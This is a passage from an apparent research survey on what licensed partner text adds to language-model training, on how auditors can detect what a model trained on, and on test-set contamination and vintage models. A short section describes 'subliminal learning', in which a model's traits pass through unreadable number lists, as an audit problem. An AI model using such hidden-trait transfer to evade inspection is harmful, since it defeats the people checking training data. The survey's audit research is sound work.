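The team describes its accounting by source as exact, but the figures for individual sources in the first two stages are estimates. These generally come from the datasets' own descriptions and are based on different ways of counting tokens. The total for each stage is exact. The figure for Genios, 150 billion tokens per pass, looks rounded. The team also listed 23 trillion tokens of text for the first stage but used only about 20 trillion of them. These records are still far better than those of most developers,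 and an outsider can tell roughly how much licensed text the model was trained on.

The effect of the licensed text is much harder to determine. Before the main run, the team trained small models on 12 mixtures, using 100 billion tokens for each. The English text stayed the same while the German and other non-English text varied. Three of the mixtures included Genios, and the table compares them with the most similar mixture without it. The last column shows each mixture's average rank on four measures, so lower is better.

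| Mixture | Filtered German web | German PDFs | Machine-translated | German Commons | Genios | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D01 | 3.04% | 1.77% | 0.93% | 0.72% | 0.80% | 1.75 |
| D12 (different web filter) | 3.04% | 1.77% | 0.93% | 0.72% | 0.80% | 3.25 |
| D03 | 3.04% | 1.77% | 2.33% | none | none | 6.50 |
| D05 | 0.30% | 1.77% | 1.40% | 2.16% | 1.20% | 10.50 |

These results don't show whether the licensed Genios text improved performance, because no two mixtures differed only in Genios. Even D01 and D03, the closest pair, also differed in the amount of machine-translated text and of German Commons, a free collection. The two best mixtures both included Genios, but the mixture with the most Genios text tied for last place, probably because it had so little filtered web text.

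The actual scores of D01 and D03 are also very close. Their accuracy on German tests was 67.4% and 67.1%, and their error in predicting German text differed by only 0.001 bits per byte. Their error in predicting English differed by ten times as much, even though both mixtures had the same English text, so the German differences could easily be chance. The experiment helped the team choose a balanced mixture, as intended, but it can't show whether the licence was worth buying.

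The finished model can't show whether the Genios articles helped, either. Soofi S has the same design as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and scores 4.6 points higher on German tests, which Droste and colleagues attribute to their choice of data. But Genios was a small part of that choice. The team also used more German text of every kind, including 571 billion tokens of machine-translated web pages in the second stage, and trained on reworded practice questions from standard tests in both languages. It left Genios out of the second stage, when developers typically concentrate their best text. That may not reflect the quality of the articles, because the team generally cut back on sources the model had already seen several times.

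In the team's tests, Soofi S averaged 77.3 in English and 85.3 in German, while Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, an open-weight model of similar size, averaged 81.3 and 87.6. A model trained on some licensed text can come fairly close to current open-weight models of its size. But 98.7% of Soofi S's first-stage text came from other sources, so it is not a good example of a model trained mainly on text from partnerships.

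### What else differs besides the arrangement

In all of these comparisons, text from institutions differs from web text in ways unrelated to how a developer obtained it, such as when it was written. Genios covers the years since 2010, while much of Common Corpus is more than a century old. A test about modern life would favour Genios even if Pleias had paid for its books and the Soofi team had scraped its newspapers.

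Genre also affects performance, as the gap between newspapers and fiction in Norway shows, and so does language. Common Corpus has much less English than the Common Pile, which puts it at a disadvantage on English tests regardless of text quality.

The benefit also depends on how much good text a developer already has. In Norway, publishers' works added 27 billion words to a corpus of 40 billion. The same amount of English text would make up less than 1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, so the Norwegian gain of 6.7% may not carry over to English.

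Publishers and libraries choose what to print and keep, so comparing their collections with the average web page partly means comparing selected text with unselected text. Developers can do some of this selection without a partnership by filtering web text more strictly.

### Testing the arrangement itself

A fair test would use the same works obtained both ways. Newspapers are the best candidates, because crawlers have captured many of their articles and the publishers hold the originals. A team could match the two by web address and date, then train five otherwise identical models on the same background text plus the following:

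| Model | Added text | Copy of the newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|
| A | Articles that a crawler captured | Scraped |
| B | The same articles | Publisher's |
| C | The same articles | Publisher's, with dates, bylines and correction notices |
| D | The same articles, plus others that only the publisher has | Publisher's |
| E | The same articles, plus an equal amount of ordinary web text | Publisher's |

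Comparing A with B would show how much a cleaner copy helps, and comparing B with C would show how much it helps to include the publisher's records in the training text. Comparing D with E would show whether a model learns more from articles missing from the crawl than from ordinary web pages. This last comparison includes the control that the Norwegian study lacked.

The team would have to remove other copies of the articles from the background text, or model A might learn from a clean copy on another site. All five models would need the same total amount of training. The tests should cover facts in the articles, including those the newspaper later corrected. Measuring how well each model predicts the publisher's text would favour the models that had seen text in the same format.

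The added text should also make up a large share of the corpus, perhaps a fifth, because an effect at 1% would be too small to detect. The team should train each model at least three times to see how much the scores vary by chance. Fifteen models of the size the Common Pile team used for its small comparison would need less than half the computing power of one main Mímir model. At a fifth of 28 billion tokens, the added text would be less than 4% of the Genios archive.

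The National Library of Norway and the Soofi team already have both kinds of text. GPT-NL, the government-backed Dutch project, also has agreements with publishers and could compare their files with crawled copies. The main obstacle would probably be getting the publishers' permission, since the comparison might show that their text isn't worth its price.

Anyone could run a smaller version with public domain books by comparing Harvard's scans with Project Gutenberg's copies of the same titles. Gutenberg's text might well be better, because volunteers have proofread many of its books and nobody has corrected Harvard's word by word. With newspapers, the publisher's copy would probably do better than the scraped one. But if a better extraction program would help at least as much, it would be cheaper for a developer to improve the program and pay publishers only for articles that a crawler can't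 reach.

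## What could an auditor learn about a model from partners' records?

Even if a partner's text doesn't improve a model, the partner's records could help outsiders check what the model learned from. An auditor, such as a regulator, a court's expert, a researcher or the partner itself, might want to know whether a text was in the training corpus, whether the model retained it, or whether it shaped a particular behaviour. A model can train on a text and retain almost nothing of it, or retain it without any visible effect on its behaviour, so each question needs its own evidence.

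| What the auditor wants to know | Evidence needed | What a partner could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Was the text in the corpus? | The corpus, a reliable list of its documents, or a statistical test on the model | A manifest, and similar documents that the developer never received |
| Did the model retain it? | The model's output or internal activity when tested on the text | The exact version to test |
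| Did it shape a behaviour? | A comparison of models trained with and without the text, or an estimate of one | Identifiers for finding and removing the text |

### Searching an open corpus

With a fully open model, anyone can check whether a text was in the corpus by searching for it. Scanning trillions of tokens for every search would be too slow, so *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The paper's toy example is the string "aabaca", which has six suffixes. In alphabetical order, with their starting positions, these are a (6), aabaca (1), abaca (2), aca (4), baca (3) and ca (5). The index stores only the positions: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5.

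Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other in this list. To count how often "a" occurs, the program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with "a", which span four entries. It finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries. The real index works on tokens instead of letters and takes seven bytes per token. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average.

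Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this index to connect a model's answers to its training data. Their system covers the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents in five steps:

1. Starting from each word of the answer, it finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the corpus. It drops passages that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
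2. It keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's prompt and the answer.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace found ten documents with exactly these words. A user could open one and see the address of the original web page. This proves that the words were in the corpus, but not that the model learned the fact from any of the ten documents. The model could have learned it from the many other pages that presumably state it in different words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

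*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a second example, a short biography of Celine Dion. The matches are fragments such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", which many fan pages could contain. If one of the matching documents came from an encyclopedia and had a revision number, an auditor could tell which text was the original and which were copies, but not which of them the model had learned from.

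Exact matching also misses slightly altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method because each new name broke the match. Misread words in a library's scans would cause the same problem.

Counting phrases can help rule out an explanation for a behaviour. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) looked at the stock denials that chatbots produce when asked about their nature. OLMo 2's tendency to produce these denials stayed flat over four trillion tokens of training, even though its corpus seems to include chatbot transcripts from which it might have learned them.

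OLMo 3 also has an open corpus, Dolma 3. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) describes it as 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text with some academic PDFs. For a closed model, an auditor has to rely on a partner's manifest or on tests of the model.

### What the model retained

The simplest test of retention is to give a model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) searched ten million sentences from OLMo-7B's corpus and selected 6,831 that the model might have memorised. The model reproduced 634 of them. Llama 2's corpus is closed, so the study had to use a public corpus as a stand-in and couldn't confirm that the reproduced passages came from the model's training data. An auditor with a manifest and a list of the documents used could confirm this for a partner's text.

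Models can also retain a fact without retaining its wording. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models on subjects whose names appeared exactly once in the corpus it searched. The models' answers scored 54%, but a simple classifier using the models' internal activity scored 84%. The models had apparently stored some facts that they failed to express. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a text was missing from the corpus.

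A right answer doesn't prove that a model was trained on the material, either. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered at least 80% of questions about material in its corpus and about 44% of questions about later events. But part of this gap comes from how Ye and colleagues chose the questions, because they removed any later-event question that one of the models could answer without seeing the options.

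### Why single documents are hard to detect

When the corpus is closed, an auditor can try membership inference, which means looking for signs in a model's behaviour that it trained on a particular text. Most methods start from the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, averaged over the text. Training on a text lowers its loss, but a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, like a standard legal notice. One popular method, Min-K%, is meant to correct for this by using only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

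Researchers often report the success of these methods as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) examined a well-known test in which the training texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2023 and the unused texts were newer articles. Min-K% scored about 0.7 on this test, but about 0.5 when they compared training and unused articles from the same period.

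They then replaced the training texts in the original test with older articles that the model had never trained on, and the AUC was again 0.7. The method had been detecting the age of the articles, so in a real dispute it could have seemed to prove that a developer trained on text that the developer had never used.

One document among trillions of tokens has little effect on a large model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, using the same data in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text with documents of their own. They tossed a coin to choose one document to insert from each of 7,814 pairs with similar sources, lengths and difficulty. They then compared the resulting model with the original, which had trained on almost exactly the same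 text without the insertions.

Their main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Inserting a document lowered its loss by an average of 0.0221 more than that of its partner. This effect was consistent, with the inserted document improving more in 85% of pairs, but much too small to identify individual documents:

- Methods that used only the trained model had AUCs between about 0.52 and 0.57. Min-K% scored 0.53. On *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that matches texts by date, quality and vocabulary but not difficulty, it averages 0.66.
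- Comparing each document's loss in the two models raised the AUC to 0.77. Yet with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused documents, this method caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones.
- If one document in 500 had really been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged would be false accusations.

Repeated text is easier to detect. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. With eight copies, the method caught 79% of the inserted papers, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A partner that removes duplicates before delivery therefore makes its own text harder to detect.

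### Testing a whole collection

An auditor can combine weak evidence from many documents. In dataset inference, as Maini and colleagues describe it, someone who suspects a developer of using their texts supplies some of them, along with similar texts that the developer could not have seen. The auditor splits both groups in half and calculates 52 membership scores for every text. The auditor then fits a simple statistical model to the first halves to find which scores help separate the suspected texts from the unseen ones. Finally, the auditor applies that model to the second halves and tests whether the two groups' average results differ by more than chance would explain.

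The method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile, with no false alarms when neither group of texts had been used in training. It needed at most 1,000 texts, and about 100 were enough for more than half of the parts. But the suspected and unseen texts have to come from the same source and not differ systematically in any other way. The Pile meets this condition because its makers had set aside a sample of each part, which most writers haven't done with their work. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use rejected drafts of a book, but a rejected draft is probably rougher than the published version, and the test could detect the editing rather than the training.

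Banaei and colleagues show that a poor comparison group can make a model appear to have trained on documents it never saw. Most of the text they inserted was scientific papers from arXiv, and the model's loss also fell by 0.042 on arXiv papers they had not inserted. Inserting a particular paper lowered its loss by only about 0.023 more. When they compared 13 of the unused papers with unused posts from Stack Exchange, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers. Using more documents wouldn't fix this, because the whole collection would still differ from the comparison group.

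Dataset inference also usually needs the model's loss, which commercial services may not provide. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) uses only the model's output text. Its method trains the model further on part of the suspected collection and measures how much the model's answers to the rest change. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also doesn't need the loss, but its method can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection.

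### Withholding documents at random

A partner can create the right comparison group before it delivers anything. Suppose an archive has transcribed 10,000 letters that have never been online. It picks 5,000 at random to supply and keeps the other 5,000 private. The developer trains its model, and an auditor then measures the model's loss on all 10,000. With invented figures, the result might be:

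| Letters | Number | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 5,000 | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| Withheld | 5,000 | 2.43 | 0.50 |

The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two means would vary by chance, is √(0.50²/5,000 + 0.50²/5,000) = 0.01. The observed difference of 0.03 is three standard errors. If the model had not trained on the supplied letters, about one random draw in 740 would give a difference at least this large in this direction. Because the draw was random, the age, style or subject of the letters can't explain the difference.

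The invented difference is slightly larger than the 0.022 that Banaei and colleagues measured. With their figure, the archive would need about 9,300 letters in each group to reach three standard errors. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 pairs would give them an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. They needed so few because they compared each document's loss in two nearly identical models, which removed most of the variation in difficulty and reduced the standard deviation to 0.031. If they had used an earlier published version of the model for comparison, they would have needed 87 pairs. An auditor of a closed model probably wouldn't have a similar enough model for comparison and would have to rely on a large collection.

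This test could help enforce a contract. A publisher might supply articles only for a chatbot to look up and display, and want to check that the developer hasn't also used them for pretraining. An archive might have withdrawn permission for new models and want to test the next one. The test would need a few precautions:

- **Keep the withheld documents private.** Harvard's published books are already unsuitable. A library that is committed to open access could publish half of a new collection and delay the other half until after the audit.
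- **Group copies before the draw.** If an archive has two copies of a letter, it should supply both or withhold both. Otherwise, the model could learn a withheld letter from its copy.
- **Count every supplied document.** A developer may filter out badly scanned letters, which have a high loss. Comparing only the remaining letters with all the withheld ones would show a difference even without any training. The auditor should either include the rejected letters or apply the same filter to both groups.
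- **Fix the list in advance.** The archive could publish a fingerprint of the list before delivery to prove later that it didn't change the groups.

Withholding half of a collection leaves the developer with much less data to train on. If the archive withheld only 2,000 letters and supplied 8,000, the standard error would rise to 0.0125 and the same difference would be 2.4 standard errors. That might be a reasonable compromise, especially with a second test on a later model.

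A positive result would show that the model trained on some of the supplied letters, but not which ones. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the difference would shrink to about 0.015 if the developer used only half of the letters. A document's effect can also fade during training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, though later training to turn the model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect. These figures all come from one small model. Banaei and colleagues also inserted their documents near the end of pretraining, so the effect of a document from the first trillion tokens could be smaller.

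### Estimating what shaped a behaviour

The most direct way to find out whether a collection shaped a behaviour is to train the model again without it. For a large model this is too expensive, so researchers try to estimate the result. When the behaviour is stating a fact, *TRAK* (2023) calls this "fact tracing". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training document *d* on an answer *q*:

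influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

Here L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L(*d*) describes how small changes in each parameter would affect the loss on the document. ∇L(*q*) describes the same for the answer. The matrix H adjusts for how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. A document gets a high score if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

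To test such methods, Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents contained each one. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Searching for shared words worked well throughout, although the made-up function names made this unusually easy. These results matter for pretraining because most facts in pretraining data appear in many documents.

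The methods failed partly because they averaged over whole documents, in which only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well. If the model gives a token a probability of 99%, the token's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be under the alternative Yu and colleagues propose. Using that alternative and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

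A high influence score still doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the document. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which scores were only weakly related to the effect of removal. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that sometimes produced toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising particular groups of tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten. A manifest lists whole documents, so it would not have been detailed enough to find the cause.

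Partners' identifiers are more useful for experiments on whole collections. A developer that kept the identifiers could train two small models, one with a medical publisher's journals and one without any copy of them, and compare their answers to medical questions. This would measure the journals' effect rather than estimate it, though the result would apply most directly to small models.

### Effects that last through later training

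An experiment on Dolma 3, the OLMo 3 corpus, shows that a small part of the pretraining text can affect a model even after later training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments to about 10% of the documents in 500 billion tokens of the corpus. A language model wrote the comments in the first person, judging each document by a written set of values. The comments made up only 0.55% of the tokens. The researchers trained several three-billion-parameter models, some with the comments and some without, and then gave them all the same chatbot training.

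Models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining followed the written values more closely and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Adding the same comments only near the end of pretraining did not improve these choices, though it did make the model harder to trick into harmful answers.

The benefits shrank when the chatbot training didn't match the character in the comments. Later training can therefore hide an effect of pretraining, and an auditor who tests only the finished chatbot might miss it. The comments were also designed to change behaviour, so the same amount of text from old library books might change it much less.

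Other evidence suggests that pretraining has lasting effects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified, early in pretraining, patterns of internal activity associated with character traits. Adding these patterns to the finished chatbot's activity still changed the same traits. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies that found behaviours from pretraining harder to remove through later training than the reverse.

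### Proving what a model trained on

A developer could prove some things about its corpus without publishing it. It would compute a fingerprint of every document, then combine the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single value remained. Publishing this value would commit the developer to that list of documents, because changing any document would change the value.

The developer can later prove that a document was on the list by revealing the fingerprints that combine with the document's own at each level. For a billion documents, this takes only about 30 fingerprints. A partner with a manifest could check its own documents this way without seeing anyone else's. The developer would have to include the fingerprint of each document as delivered, since cleaning the text changes the fingerprint. If the list is sorted by fingerprint, the developer can also prove that a document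 is absent by showing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between, although this rules out only that exact version of the document.

Such a proof doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the list. An auditor could check this if the developer saved copies of the model during training and recorded the exact order of the data. The auditor would choose a short stretch of training at random, repeat it from one saved copy and see whether the result matches the next. Banaei and colleagues did something close to this for their own purposes when they rebuilt OLMo 2's data order and checked the inserted text against a manifest they had fixed in advance. But they deliberately changed the data, so they didn't test how closely an exact repeat would match.

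An auditor doing this would need to compare the models' parameters, not just their average performance. Two official OLMo 2 runs that used the same data in different orders differed in their loss on unused text by only 0.0001 on average. Even if the developer has been honest, the repeated run may not match the original perfectly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The auditor therefore has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide a little undeclared text within that allowance.

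A repeat also requires someone to see the data, even if only inside the developer's own building. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by proving mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. In principle, a developer could prove every step of training this way, but proving a step takes far more computation than the step itself, so the method is impractical for a large model.

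### Text that reading can't check

Partners' records cover only a small part of most corpora. If a developer added all of Harvard's books to Dolma 3, they would make up about 4% of the combined text. An auditor with perfect records for the books would learn nothing from them about the other 96%.

Text written by other language models is a particular problem because it can pass on traits that no reader would notice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues ran in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer containing anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats much more often than before.

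Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. One student named wolves in 98% of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, but in about 1% when the instructions described it as a different chatbot. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small add-on.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree that LoRA is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they produced the effect in a small model while training all its parameters. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training corpora and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When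 the two had different starting parameters and had seen their data in a different order, only 19% of students did, and the median increase among them was 0.8 points.

Reading the number lists would not have revealed the preference, because no single list contained a message. In some models, much of the preference passed through even when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred as often as in the originals. These experiments involved additional training on text from one teacher, so they don't show whether a little generated text in a huge pretraining corpus would have the same effect.

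Partners' collections also contain generated text, since language models transcribed Boston's newspapers and repaired Pleias's old scans. Nobody seems to have tested whether a transcription can pass on traits in the same way. It may not, since the transcribing model mostly has to copy what is on the page. Researchers could test this fairly easily by training one small model on the new Boston transcriptions and another on the conventional OCR text, then comparing their preferences.

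## Would partnerships keep test questions out of training data?

Test scores are meant to show how well a model handles questions it hasn't seen. If its training data contains the test questions or answers, a problem called contamination, the scores can be misleadingly high. Partners' records should help, because a developer that knows a document's source and date can leave it out if it might contain test material. But partners also supply many of the texts that test makers draw on.

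### Copies, paraphrases and source passages

Test makers often publish their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where crawlers collect them. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that anyone who tests a commercial model also has to send it the questions, which the company could store and use to train a later model. They also describe a case of possible contamination. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. In a later check, the model solved all ten pre-2021 problems it was given and none of the more recent ones.

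A corpus can still contain related text after a developer has deleted every exact copy of a test question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions and text generated by other models.

Finally, a corpus can contain the passage a question is based on. SQuAD, a reading test, asks about passages from Wikipedia, so the passages are public even where the questions are private. QNLI's sentences also come from Wikipedia, which is why they turned up so often in C4. This overlap can undermine a test that supplies a passage and asks what it means, because a model that has memorised the passage may not need to read it. It is not a problem for a test that asks for facts, since learning them from an encyclopedia is legitimate.

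### Why filters miss paraphrases

Most developers look for contamination by searching for shared sequences of words or characters. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and of 50 characters for GPT-4. Thirteen words in a row rarely match by chance, so a match is good evidence of a copy. But the GPT-3 method misses a copied question if every thirteenth word has been changed.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for "semantic duplicates", training texts that teach a model to solve a test question without sharing its wording. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, includes the task of flattening a nested list (turning a list of lists into a single list). The training data for OLMo 3 includes a function that does this by a different method and has very little code in common with MBPP's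 solution.

The search covered all of OLMo 3's later training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program converted each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that roughly represents its meaning. For each test question, the researchers asked a language model to judge whether the texts with the closest embeddings were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the Codeforces problems, but none for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories.

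The researchers then ran several developers' filters on the duplicate pairs they had found.

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| OLMo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages make the filters look slightly worse than they are, because the OLMo team had already filtered its data and the remaining pairs were mostly ones that such methods miss.

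Spiesberger and colleagues call the 76% figure for Codeforces a lower bound because their judge missed many real duplicates in a manual check, but false matches could also inflate it. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted just 1.4% of them would find a "duplicate" for about 76% of the problems by chance. In the manual check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, although a second model rechecked the pairs it accepted. A more cautious figure is 28%, the share of Codeforces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. False matches are much less of a concern for the MBPP result, because about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates.

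Exact copies of test questions got through as well. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the data for one of OLMo 3's later training stages. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the data was public, and the OLMo team has since corrected it.

### How duplicates affect scores

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the MuSR problems. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% or more on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Its score on a related detective test didn't change, but that score was near chance both before and after fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence that the skill failed to transfer.

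Another, more realistic experiment used four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples, based on the rate found for MBPP. Scores on the unseen half were 10 to 11 percentage points higher than with clean data in all three models tested. On ZebraLogic, however, rewritten puzzles barely helped and sometimes lowered the score. All of these experiments involved fine-tuning on a small set of examples up to ten times. The same duplicates scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens could have a much smaller effect.

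If the MuSR result holds more widely, deleting a test's own questions from the training data isn't enough. A publisher's workbook could raise a model's score without containing any of those questions, because its exercises are of the same kind.

### What a date can exclude

A document can't contain a test question written after it. If a test came out in June 2026 and its makers wrote every question from scratch, a newspaper archive that ends in May can't contain copies or paraphrases of those questions. Developers can rarely rule this out for scraped pages, because they mostly don't know when the pages were written.

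Identifiers let a developer exclude a particular source. Suppose a test's questions came from one publisher's chemistry textbooks. A developer with a manifest could remove those books and show an auditor the list. The developer would still have to search its scraped pages for copies of the books, as it would for copies of Wikipedia articles.

However, dates don't help with material older than the test. Programmers were flattening nested lists long before MBPP came out in 2021, so a developer that discarded everything written since then would still have many duplicates of that exercise.

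### Models that stop at a fixed year

The clearest test of exclusion by date comes from vintage models like TypewriterLM and talkie-1930, whose training text stops at a chosen year. *History LLMs*, by Ranke-4B's developers Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, explains that historians want such models because a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed, and instructions can't remove that knowledge from a model trained on modern text. According to Kocur, Ranke-4B is a family of four-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

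Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest of the vintage models discussed here. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests overall. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on core language understanding and arithmetic.

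Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction" and used this property to test whether such models could learn to program. They gave pairs of vintage and modern models of various sizes a Python test called HumanEval, with a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse, though they slowly improved with size. All of their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that shifts every letter forward by five places, and the model wrote the function that undoes the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest success, but the model can't have memorised the answer from a book printed before 1931.

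TypewriterLM, the 1913 model built mainly from Harvard's books, has been checked more thoroughly for later knowledge. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 2,344 events, dated 1700 to 2025, from Wikipedia's timelines. They measured how surprising each event was to several models. Surprise rose around the vintage models' cut-offs but stayed roughly flat for a modern Llama model. They then asked the models about 1,744 of the events. A strict pass required the correct year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the detail.

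| Model | Cut-off | Events before it (strict / relaxed) | Events after it (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version on the strict test | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The results in the right-hand column are encouraging, but the models also failed most questions about events they should have known about. A model that recalls so little could have trained on a fair amount of later text without it showing in its answers.

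### How later text got in

Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to dates in library catalogues. The catalogue's main date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so if a series started before 1913, all its later volumes passed the filter too. The Harvard team had rejected periodicals' dates for a similar reason.

One leak concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The probable source is a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The match is uncertain because the date in the model's output was 27 November, while the date in the volume is 18 October. An earlier version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

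Levine and colleagues had similar problems with wrong dates, and with modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An early version of talkie could produce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model can produce some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany afterwards. At launch, outsiders couldn't search for the documents containing these facts because the corpus wasn't public. Willison, a software blogger, quotes Levine as hoping to share the data or scripts to rebuild it.

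Better transcription can introduce leaks too. For the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional OCR output reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions, and simple clean-up raised this to about 70%. Vision-language models read old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. The new transcriptions of Boston's newspapers could have this fault, so a developer building a vintage model should check them against the Tesseract text before relying on an issue's date.

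A model can also pick up modern influence after pretraining. The talkie team used Claude models to judge and polish the chatbot's answers, and a smaller version of the chatbot started answering in the style of internet listicles. Luo and colleagues limited modern influence by taking the example answers from old documents and accepting only words from the source passage or a short list of common words.

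Without catalogue dates, the problem is much worse. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a Chinese model whose training data was meant to stop at 1840, built from collections that rarely date a book more precisely than by dynasty. The first attempt dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. It assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. When Liu prompted the resulting model with the names of the Qing emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign, which began after the cutoff.

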